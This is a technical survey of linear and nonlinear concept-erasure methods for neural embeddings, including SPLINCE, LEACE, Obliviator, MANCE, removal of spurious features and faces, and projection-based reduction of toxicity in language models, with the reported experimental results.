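A new linear classifier can recover t from any of these embeddings by adjusting its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers trained on their outputs without regularisation make identical predictions, provided the training problem has a unique solution. The projections differ only in their range, the subspace where the edited embeddings lie, so an invertible linear map converts one set into the other.

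The range matters in two common situations:

- **The classifier stays frozen.** Weights of (1, 0), fitted before the edit, give outputs of 0.5t, 0.8t and t.
- **Training penalises large weights.** To output t, a classifier needs weights of length at least 1.41 after SAL, 1.21 after LEACE and 1 after SPLINCE, so the penalty is smallest for SPLINCE.

Experiments confirmed that SPLINCE's advantage disappeared as the penalty approached zero.

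### Results for SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish professors from other people in Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies. They varied the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, and tested on data without that correlation. When the two labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction. Its lead in accuracy grew with the correlation, both overall and in the group with the lowest accuracy. The same happened when the task was detecting toxic comments and the concept being removed was the comments' language.

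The advantage disappeared on the full dataset with all 28 professions, perhaps because gender and profession are less correlated there. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, frozen | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |
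| SPLINCE | 81.11 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 13.27 |

No method closed more than about two points of the 14-point gap. Holstege and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT on professions. The RLACE study also found that erasing gender from models fine-tuned this way barely changed the gap.

SPLINCE is better suited to language models because their output layer normally stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts about people in various jobs and measured the odds that the next word would be "he" rather than "she". Each job had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They erased the stereotype score and tried to keep the factual one. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no influence.

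| Model and score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

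All three methods nearly removed the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most factual influence. But preserving a covariance exactly does not preserve the behaviour that depends on it, and SPLINCE still changed the amount of factual influence. The factor measuring this influence rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor reached 78.17, five times the original.

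Photographs of faces show the same kind of exaggeration. Holstege and colleagues used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the raw pixels while preserving whether the person wore glasses. On average, it darkened the glasses of people who wore them without smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of people who smiled without glasses.

Another test used Winobias, a set of sentences that each mention two professions and a pronoun. The model must name the profession the pronoun refers to, even when the answer contradicts a gender stereotype. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other projections in two of three Llama models, especially on the sentences that contradict stereotypes.

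SPLINCE's accuracy on Winobias fell as Holstege and colleagues edited more layers of Llama 2 7B. The task has 40 possible answers, so SPLINCE must preserve many covariance directions at once, which leaves less freedom to keep the overall change small. The researchers don't yet have a theory of when preserving the covariance improves a frozen model.

### Soft filters

The reasoning behind SPLINCE's theorem also shows why shrinking a direction does not erase it. If an edit multiplies a coordinate by 0.1, a new probe can make the same predictions by multiplying its weight on that coordinate by 10, and it can compensate in this way for any factor except zero.

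Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested a filter of this kind. A conceptor is a soft filter fitted to the covariance of a model's activations, and its complement weakens the directions in which those activations vary most. It multiplies the component along an eigenvector with variance λ by

1 / (1 + α²λ),

where α is a setting called the aperture. With α = 0.05, a direction with a variance of 100 shrinks to 80% of its size. No finite variance gives a factor of zero, so the filter is always invertible.

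They applied it to three language models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, then trained new linear probes on the edited activations. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| Edit | Balanced accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.893 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.893 |
| One random direction deleted | 0.893 |
| LEACE, one direction | 0.663 |
| INLP, 20 directions | 0.669 |

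The soft filter removed no information that the probes could use. LEACE removed a lot, but probe accuracy stayed above chance. LEACE guarantees exactly zero covariance between the embeddings and the concept only on the data used to fit the projection. Razdan and Balamurugan fitted it on 120 examples with over a thousand dimensions and tested it on other examples, for which the estimated direction was slightly wrong.

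The filter can still change what a model writes, because the weights in the model's layers stay fixed. In a separate experiment, Razdan and Balamurugan applied the filter and then doubled every deviation from the average activation, a common additional step. The filter alone shrank no direction by more than about 17%, so the complete edit stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

They then kept the doubling and compared answers with and without the filter. The filter changed the text in 285 of 480 pairs but had no consistent effect on how strongly the answers showed the trait. Across twelve combinations of model and trait, the average change ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero. They did not test larger apertures, which shrink directions more, on generated text.

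### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Zero covariance makes class means equal but leaves other differences in place. Suppose one class has the values −1 and 1, and the other has −3 and 3. Both means are zero, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly.

Such differences are common in real embeddings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a test on 300-dimensional embeddings in which probes predicted a two-class concept with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it. LEOPARD, a projection designed to match the classes' whole distributions, lowered probe accuracy only to 75.8% after removing 225 of the 300 dimensions. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lowered it to 53.7%, close to chance, and reduced main-task accuracy from 75.8% to 73.9%.

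An eraser can even add nonlinear traces of the concept if it uses the label of the embedding it edits. EleutherAI derived the smallest edit that uses labels, which shifts each class by a fixed amount so that the class means coincide. In the example with variances 4 and 1, suppose two equally large classes have means (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Shifting both means to the origin gives a mean squared change of 0.5, compared with 1.6 for LEACE.

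A smaller example shows how the shift can backfire:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| After | −0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 1.25 |

Both class means are now 0.5. Before the edit, no classifier could label more than six of the eight points correctly, because the classes shared the values 0 and 1. The edited classes share no values, so a nonlinear classifier can label every point correctly. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

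Ordinary LEACE computes the edited embedding from the original alone, so the result can't contain more information about the concept than the original did. The label-dependent version can add such information, but it is safer when the edited activations go back into a frozen model, which can't learn the new pattern.

### Obliviator

To hide a concept from every classifier, an eraser must make the embedding statistically independent of it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance compares the embedding's own coordinates with the concept, while HSIC adds up squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the embedding and of the concept. For n examples, the estimate is

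HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K holds the similarity of every pair of embeddings, L holds the similarity of their labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is high if similar embeddings tend to share a label. With a suitable similarity function and unlimited data, it is zero only if the embedding and the concept are independent.

Earlier methods computed nonlinear features of the embeddings and then erased the concept linearly from those features. Akbari and colleagues point out that a classifier can still apply another nonlinear function to the result. Obliviator instead trains an encoder network whose output has low HSIC with the unwanted concept. The output must also keep high HSIC with the original embedding and, if available, with the task labels.

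These aims compete, so Obliviator works in rounds. After each round, it finds functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to keep but not at all with the concept, and uses them as the next round's input. This makes that information easier for the next encoder to preserve.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit the embeddings directly. They start from the hypothesis that natural embeddings lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that leaving this surface damages other information. Each round of their method has three steps:

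1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, retraining it every eight rounds, and compute the direction in which each embedding would change the prediction fastest.
2. Find the embedding's nearest neighbours among the original embeddings, compute the principal components of that neighbourhood, and keep only the part of the direction that lies along the strongest ones.
3. Reduce the embedding's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a set fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.

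This is the reverse of AlphaEdit, which confines weight changes to directions that existing inputs hardly use. MANCE changes the embeddings and is designed to keep them looking natural.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), for a total of 39 settings. Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, in percentage points. Each method could lower accuracy on a related task, such as predicting professions, by no more than a set limit of one or five points. The table counts the settings that reached chance among those where the method stayed within the limit.

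| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without neighbourhoods | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

Gender was the hardest concept to remove without harm, because it is strongly correlated with profession. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of 13 models and Obliviator on none. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on only three.

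The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain. The table implies that Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit in all 39 settings, but in another comparison by Avitan and colleagues it did so in only 13 and leaked nothing in those 13.

The best round for each method was chosen using the test data, which makes every method with several rounds look better than it would on new examples. The version without neighbourhoods used one step size for all embeddings, so its poor results may be partly due to the loss of individual step limits. MANCE took about eight minutes on one high-end processor, while LEACE took seconds.

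### An autoencoder with the concept supplied separately

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective than Obliviator's. An encoder turns the embedding x into an erased version e(x), and a decoder tries to rebuild x from e(x) and the concept label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c),

averaged over the data for the first term. The decoder receives the concept separately, so the encoder can leave it out without making reconstruction harder. Everything else must pass through e(x).

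Simai and colleagues argue that Obliviator's way of preserving information is flawed, because a high HSIC with the original embedding depends on the chosen similarity function and doesn't necessarily mean the encoder has kept as much information as possible. Reconstruction accuracy is a more direct test of how much it has kept.

The next table compares the two methods on the Bias in Bios dataset. The figures are approximate accuracies in percent, taken where the methods hid gender about equally well. Obliviator's range covers versions trained with and without profession labels. The autoencoder did not use these labels.

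| Embeddings | Gender | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The autoencoder kept 5 to 13 points more profession accuracy than the best Obliviator result. Its lead was smaller on tweets, where the concept to remove was the writer's race, estimated from dialect. Compared with the version of Obliviator trained with task labels, it did equally well on one task and better on another when little information about race remained.

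Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together remove the concept and keep everything else. The proof requires the other information to be independent of the concept, which is not true of gender and profession. In a simulation, small violations of this requirement caused only small losses. Training also does not guarantee that the network reaches either condition, so the evidence for erasure on real data comes from probes and statistical tests, and a stronger classifier might recover more of the concept.

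The methods also differ in how their outputs can be used. MANCE returns an embedding of the original size that can go straight back into a language model. Obliviator's output can have a different size, and the autoencoder's e(x) is a new code that the model's later layers were not trained on. Decoding e(x) gives an ordinary embedding, but the decoder needs a value for the concept and puts that value back into the embedding. Simai and colleagues did not compare their method with MANCE, so it is unclear which preserves more at the same level of leakage.

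## Making classifiers ignore backgrounds, noise and identity

Concept erasure prevents a whole family of classifiers from extracting a feature from the embeddings. Often an engineer only needs a single classifier to stop relying on the feature, even if the embeddings still contain it. The feature is usually spurious, such as the background of a photograph, and it is hard to remove because it is correlated with the label in the training data.

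### How erasing a background harms the task

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, with 90% of them photographed against the matching background. Let b be 1 for a land background and −1 for water, let t be 1 for a landbird and −1 for a waterbird, and let the embedding be (b, t). The covariance between b and t is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the embedding's covariance with the background is (1, 0.8), which has a nonzero component along the bird-type coordinate.

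LEACE has to delete that direction to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the background, which turns the embedding into (0, t − 0.8b). Deleting only the first coordinate would leave t.

| Image | Share of training images | After LEACE | After deleting b only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 45% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | 45% | −0.2 | −1 |
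| Waterbird on land | 5% | −1.8 | −1 |

After LEACE, the average is zero for both backgrounds, as linear guardedness requires. But the two common kinds of image now lie only 0.2 from the class boundary, so a little noise can push them across it. Mean projection and SPLINCE have the same problem, because they delete the same direction.

Deleting only b treats all four groups alike but gives up linear guardedness, because the background of 90% of the training images can still be predicted from bird type alone. LEACE's guarantee holds only while bird type and background remain correlated in the same way. If they are unrelated in new photographs, t − 0.8b averages −0.8 on land and 0.8 on water, so the background can again be predicted from it, but not from t. Deleting only b is therefore better for a classifier that must work in new places.

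### Joint subspace estimation

In real embeddings, nobody knows in advance which directions hold the background. Holstege and colleagues estimate them together with the task's directions in their 2024 method, joint subspace estimation. It assumes that the two sets of directions are perpendicular, and has four steps:

1. Train two logistic classifiers at once, one for the background and one for the bird, with the constraint that their weight vectors are perpendicular.
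2. Delete the bird classifier's direction from the embeddings and repeat step 1 until no bird direction remains. The background direction found at that point is perpendicular to all the bird directions.
3. Save that background direction, delete it from the original embeddings, and return to step 1. Stop when no further background direction passes the tests below.
4. Delete all the saved background directions from the original embeddings and train the final bird classifier on the result.

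A direction counts as a background direction only if statistical tests show that it predicts the background better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the bird. INLP already used the first condition. The second is new and keeps directions that mainly encode the bird, even if they also reveal the background, so the method does not guarantee linear guardedness.

Both tests compare average losses, giving equal weight to the four combinations of bird and background. With equal weights, a direction that encodes only bird type predicts the background no better than chance, because it is right for two combinations and wrong for the other two. Without them, it would seem to predict the background very well, since it would be right for 90% of the images.

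The weighting makes the tests depend heavily on rare images. In a sample of 1,000 images with a 90% match, the four groups contain 450, 450, 50 and 50. If the losses vary equally within each group, the two small groups contribute 90% of the variance of the average. The method therefore needs more data when the correlation is stronger. In simulations, INLP got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the task's own features predict the background.

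The second test can also give the wrong result if backgrounds are much easier to predict than birds, because even a bird direction might then predict the background better. Holstege and colleagues correct for this by shifting the test's threshold according to how well the first pair of classifiers performs.

### Accuracy on the hardest groups

Holstege and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to recognise the type of bird, and the spurious feature is the background. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is a pair of exclamation marks after the second sentence.

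They fine-tuned an image network or BERT on each dataset, edited the model's last-layer embeddings and trained a new linear classifier on them. The next table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups when the label and the spurious feature matched in 90% of the training data but were unrelated in the test data. Balanced sampling shows the classifier all four groups equally often, without deleting anything.

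| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.40 | 55.32 | 49.70 |
| INLP | 71.80 | 57.40 | 48.13 |
| RLACE | 57.41 | 57.20 | 61.15 |
| LEACE | 61.11 | 59.64 | 67.63 |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.77 | 74.36 | 63.42 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.62 | 77.92 | 68.75 |

On Waterbirds, joint subspace estimation did as well as it had when bird type and background were uncorrelated in the training data (87.57%). LEACE and RLACE did worse than no correction at all, for the reason the example suggests. The uncorrected classifier recognised 98% of landbirds on land and 77% of landbirds on water. LEACE reversed this bias, with figures of 61% and 91%. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction show a similar error with INLP, where the classifier mistook a waterbird for a landbird because of the water in the background.

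Joint subspace estimation was less successful on MultiNLI, where LEACE scored four points higher. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT had mixed the two concepts in the same directions. In a related test, they fine-tuned BERT only on sentences without the exclamation marks, so that it would not learn to rely on them. Removing information about the marks from the embeddings should then not have reduced accuracy, but it did with every removal method except joint subspace estimation.

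The method assumes that the task and spurious directions are orthogonal, but it tolerates some departure from this. When the true directions in simulated data were 75° apart, it removed a little of the task information and left a little of the spurious feature, but still did better than the other removal methods.

Balanced sampling is simpler, and in this table it matches joint subspace estimation on Waterbirds and beats it on the other two datasets. Its advantage on the images grew when the match rose to 95%. The case for joint subspace estimation is stronger when few images have background labels, because it needs those labels only to find the subspace and can train the final classifier on all the images. With 500 such labels, joint subspace estimation did slightly better than balanced sampling on the worst groups in both image datasets. It also gives researchers a set of directions to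 inspect.

### Training a network to keep noise apart

If a network's embeddings mix information about a bird with information about the background, no projection can separate the two cleanly. Researchers can instead train the network to put unwanted variation in directions the classifier doesn't need.

Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, do this with a penalty on the embeddings just before the output layer. Written out class by class, the penalty is

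Σ_c p_c² μ_cᵀWμ_c,

where p_c is the share of images in class c, μ_c is the mean embedding of that class, and W is the covariance of embeddings around their own class means. Suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with variances of 4 and 9 along the two coordinates within each class. The penalty is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. The variance of 9 costs nothing because it is perpendicular to both means. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving variation into such directions, without eliminating it.

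Image networks trained to recognise eight types of blood cell were tested on images with 11 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. All the networks had an ordinary penalty on large weights, and one version also had a penalty that pushes the classes' mean embeddings towards being perpendicular and equally long. The last column shows how much of the change in embeddings caused by corruption lay in the class directions, the span of the class means.

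| Added penalty | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Corruption in class directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.81% | 57.93% | 61.0% |
| Perpendicular class means | 97.84% | 57.27% | 57.9% |
| Signal-noise factorization | 97.43% | 61.03% | 16.3% |

Signal-noise factorization moved most of the corruption out of the class directions, although it penalized normal variation within classes, not these corruptions. The separation is still far from complete. Eight class means span at most 8 of the 512 dimensions, so even 16.3% of the corruption is about ten times the share that eight random directions would hold on average.

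To remove the effects of image corruption, Kirti and Zylberberg subtracted each clean image's embedding from that of its corrupted version and computed the top singular vectors of these differences. They projected those directions out of the embeddings of corrupted test images without changing the output layer. In one kind of network, removing ten directions estimated from separate validation images raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3%. Removing more directions gradually reduced the gain. In the other two kinds of network, the same procedure lowered accuracy, presumably because some of the directions affected by corruption also helped distinguish the classes.

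Estimating the directions requires clean and corrupted versions of the same images. The directions are also largely different for each type of corruption, so the projection may do little against an unanticipated type. The evidence comes from three training runs per method, all using a single network design.

### Removing faces from video embeddings

Some unwanted information is sensitive rather than misleading. A system that watches surveillance video for fights or accidents usually doesn't need to know who is in the picture. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Video Anomaly Detection through Orthogonal Subspace Projection*, add a projection to such a system and train it along with the rest of the network:

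1. Start with a trainable matrix of k rows, and use a QR decomposition to turn them into k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of Q.
2. Replace each video embedding f with f − QQᵀf.
3. Train the matrix on the detection task, so that it learns to delete directions that the detector does better without.
4. To target faces, also pass images of faces through the same network to get a face embedding f_face, and add the penalty 1 − cos(f_face, QQᵀf) to the training loss when a face is present.

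The penalty shrinks when the deleted part of the video embedding points in the same direction as the face embedding. After training, Q stays fixed and the system no longer needs face images.

The next table shows results on ShanghaiTech, a set of surveillance videos. Leakage is the accuracy of a linear probe on a yes-or-no question about each attribute, such as whether a face is present or, for gait, whether someone is running. Without projection, the detector had an AUROC of 83.8%.

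| Attribute removed | Leakage before | Leakage after | Detection AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 78.2% | 61.4% | 85.3% |
| Gender | 74.5% | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| Clothing colour | 69.3% | 55.2% | 84.6% |
| Gait | 71.0% | 57.9% | 83.2% |

Detection improved slightly for every attribute except gait, probably because running can itself be a sign of an unusual event, just as a bird's background can be a clue to its species.

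In a comparison of privacy methods, blurring faces in the video lowered leakage the most, from 42% to 18%, but reduced AUROC from 96.8% to 93.5%. The face-guided projection lowered leakage to 22% and raised AUROC to 97.3%. These leakage figures are hard to interpret because a lower one does not always mean better privacy. A probe that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 42% of the time does worse than chance, and reversing its answers would make it correct 58% of the time.

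A test of identity gives stronger results. Wang and colleagues trained a linear map from the video embeddings to those of a face-recognition network and measured how often the result matched the right person. For one detector on ShanghaiTech, the rate fell from 99% to 1%. The best setting for this dataset deleted four directions in each projection layer, and it would be surprising if so few held almost everything that distinguishes people. The training signal also averages several faces, so it mainly captures what faces have in common. Trying to recover identity with a nonlinear map would be a harder test.

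### Fixing a concept's direction in advance

The video method learns where the sensitive information lies, whereas Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose the direction before training. They trained very small autoencoders on RGB colours, using unit-length embeddings with four or five dimensions.

They chose v = (1, 0, 0, 0) as the direction for red in the four-dimensional version. During training, they added the penalty 1 − xᵀv for embeddings x of examples labelled red, which pulled those embeddings towards v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. A second penalty, applied to all examples, pushed nearly identical embeddings apart so that the colours spread out.

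Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression projects v out of each embedding while the network runs, so an engineer can switch it off. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write or read the first coordinate, and rescales the remaining coordinates to length one. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error when the network rebuilt each colour. Replacing pure red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average.

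| Colour | Suppression | Ablation | Suppression, reserved direction | Ablation, reserved direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablation destroyed cyan along with red in the first version, probably because the network had placed cyan, the opposite of red, near (−1, 0, 0, 0) on the same axis. Anchoring red to a direction does not stop the network from using that direction for something else. The last two columns come from a five-dimensional version with extra penalties that pushed all colours away from the first coordinate, while the labelled examples pulled red back. This reserved the coordinate for red, and ablation then left cyan intact.

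Even the first version of suppression did not remove cyan, although the projection as written should delete negative components as well as positive ones. The actual procedure may have acted only on embeddings that pointed towards red.

The table shows the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs of each version. Across all the runs, ablation was less consistent than suppression. Colours are also an unusually easy case because it is clear which ones resemble red. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that a transformer might carry an anchored concept past the constrained layer through the residual stream. They have not yet tested the method on a language model.

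### Controls for subspace tests

An experiment that edits a subspace and measures the change in accuracy needs controls, because deleting or keeping almost any large set of directions has some effect. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used two controls in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, which studies how image networks encode the distance to objects.

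They trained a linear probe to estimate depth, computed the singular value decomposition of its weights, and kept only the embeddings' components along the top k directions. They then ran the original probe on these components without retraining it. With the full embeddings from DINOv2, one of the networks, 91.6% of depth estimates were within about 25% of the truth. Keeping about 64 directions was enough to come close to that result. As controls, they tried k random directions and the residual left after deleting the top k. In both cases, fewer than 18% of estimates were that accurate.

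The random control shows that the number of directions alone does not explain the result. It is a fairly weak test, because 64 random directions hold on average only 1.6% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional embedding, and a probe trained on full embeddings would be expected to fail on so little. For the same reason, random deletion may be too mild a control in experiments that delete directions instead of keeping them. For example, Kirti and Zylberberg's ten corruption directions probably have unusually high variance. Deleting ten random directions would test whether the gain depends on which directions are deleted, and deleting ten high-variance directions unrelated to corruption would test whether it depends on more than variance.

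The residual control shows whether the chosen subspace contains everything the probe uses, but the rest of the embedding may still contain depth information. If k is large enough, the residual lies in the probe's null space, so the probe gives the same output for every image. To find out what the residual contains, a researcher has to train a new probe on it, as INLP does after each projection. This matters most for claims about privacy, because an attacker can train a new classifier.

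Researchers also need to fit the subspace on different data than they use to measure its effect. When Kirti and Zylberberg estimated the corruption directions from the test images, accuracy reached 76.43%. When they used validation images instead, accuracy was 69.3%, and almost half of the apparent gain disappeared. They acknowledge that the higher figure is optimistic because they had fitted part of the subspace to the images used for evaluation.

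Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because they tried 11 values of k and reported the best result on the test images. Their description of the data is also inconsistent, since an appendix says they corrupted only the test images, but the main experiment requires corrupted validation images. A stricter procedure would use one set of images to estimate the directions, another to choose how many to delete, and a third to measure accuracy.

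## Removing toxic, false or unwanted content from generative models

Developers of generative models use projection to try to stop a language model from producing insults, a captioning model from describing objects that are not in the photograph, or an image generator from imitating a particular artist. They usually leave most of the model frozen, so the edited vectors must still work as inputs to the frozen layers. Projection can also weaken a model's safety training.

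### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

The usual way to make a language model less toxic is preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, takes pairs of texts and adjusts the weights in many small steps, so that the better text in each pair becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, use the same kind of pairs but replace the training with a projection. Their method, ProFS, edits each layer from the middle of the model upwards:

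1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, and subtract the non-toxic embedding from the toxic one in each pair. The differences are the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. Average the non-toxic embeddings to get μ, and project its direction out of every row: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Compute the top k right singular vectors of T, v₁, …, v_k. These are the strongest directions in the differences.
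4. Replace the second weight matrix W of the layer's feed-forward block with (I − Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ)W.

After the edit, the block cannot write anything along the deleted directions. The residual stream can still carry a component along them from the token embeddings, the attention layers or earlier blocks.

The subtraction in step 1 is meant to cancel whatever the two sentences share, such as their subject. To see what was left, Uppaal and colleagues multiplied the singular vectors by GPT-2's unembedding matrix and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. The first two vectors gave mostly swear words, while the third and fourth gave words about general topics such as politics. The researchers therefore deleted two directions from each edited layer of GPT-2 Medium. They deleted ten from larger models.

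Step 2 protects the direction of μ, which corresponds to commas and words such as "the". Without this step, GPT-2's toxicity score fell much further, to 9.91%, but its perplexity rose to 94.89 and its text became nonsense. Deleting a large shared component helped when Mu and Viswanath compared already trained word vectors, but a running model cannot form sentences without it.

The next table compares ProFS with DPO on GPT-2 Medium. The toxicity score comes from a classifier that rates the model's continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

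| Method | Training pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.00% | 29.70 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.26% | 29.86 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.83% | 32.50 |

ProFS lowered toxicity about twice as much as DPO with a quarter of the data, but made the model's predictions slightly worse. Fifty pairs were enough for ProFS to reduce toxicity substantially. On Mistral 7B, the average score on seven general tasks fell from 64.23 to 63.59 with ProFS and rose to 65.32 with DPO.

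Wrong labels hardly affect ProFS. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row t into −t, and the singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, the sum of the products ttᵀ. Since (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ, the swap leaves that sum unchanged. It does change μ, but only slightly, because both sentences contain common words. In tests with half the labels wrong, ProFS worked almost as well as before, while DPO did not.

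ProFS is robust in this way because it deletes the whole line along which toxic and non-toxic text differ, so it makes no difference which end is toxic. Badly matched pairs can still cause problems. If the two sentences in a pair were about different subjects, their difference would encode the subject, and ProFS might delete that.

Uppaal and colleagues also argue that ProFS is a "denoised" version of one DPO step. In a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO gradient is an average of terms built from the embeddings that ProFS uses. Averaging cancels the noise in these terms only over many pairs, whereas ProFS uses singular value decomposition to separate the strongest shared directions from the noise. In GPT-2, the first DPO gradients overlapped with the toxic subspace far more than random matrices did, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs. This supports the comparison for the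 first step, but full DPO training takes many steps.

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) also report that ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO while using less data. But when they extracted the strongest direction from each layer of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, only some of the directions corresponded to swear words. The last layer's direction corresponded to tokens such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting", so deleting it would remove something other than toxicity.

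Duan and colleagues' own method, GLOSS, pools the directions from all layers and keeps those whose top tokens appear on a list of bad words. It then computes the principal components of the selected directions and projects them out of every feed-forward block. They report lower toxicity than with ProFS. However, choosing directions by a list of bad words favours profanity and can miss politely worded threats. Some evidence suggests that ProFS works beyond profanity. After an edit based on 500 pairs about general helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge preferred the edited Mistral's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

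Duan and colleagues also show why removing individual toxic vectors is not enough. Switching off the 500 most toxic columns of W lowered the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. A feed-forward block's output is a weighted sum of the columns of W, so the remaining columns can still add up to the toxic direction. For example, suppose the columns are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the toxic direction is (1, 0). Removing the first column leaves the other two, which sum to (2, 0). Projection prevents this by setting the first coordinate of every column to zero.

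There is little independent evidence about side effects. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, reviewed 27 papers on improving models without training but did not test ProFS. Of the methods they tested, editing internal activations improved truthfulness and reduced bias the most, but it often made the models less useful.

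### Overlapping concepts

An orthogonal projection can damage concepts that overlap with the one it deletes. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *PaCE*, illustrate this with an activation that means "red apple". Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "apple" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Deleting the component along "red" leaves (0, 0.8). This is no longer "apple", because the deletion also removed the part of "apple" that lay along "red". An oblique projection instead splits the activation into "red" and "apple" and subtracts only "red", which leaves "apple" intact at (0.6, 0.8).

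As with SPLINCE, the difference matters because the model's later layers are frozen and still respond to "apple" at its old position.

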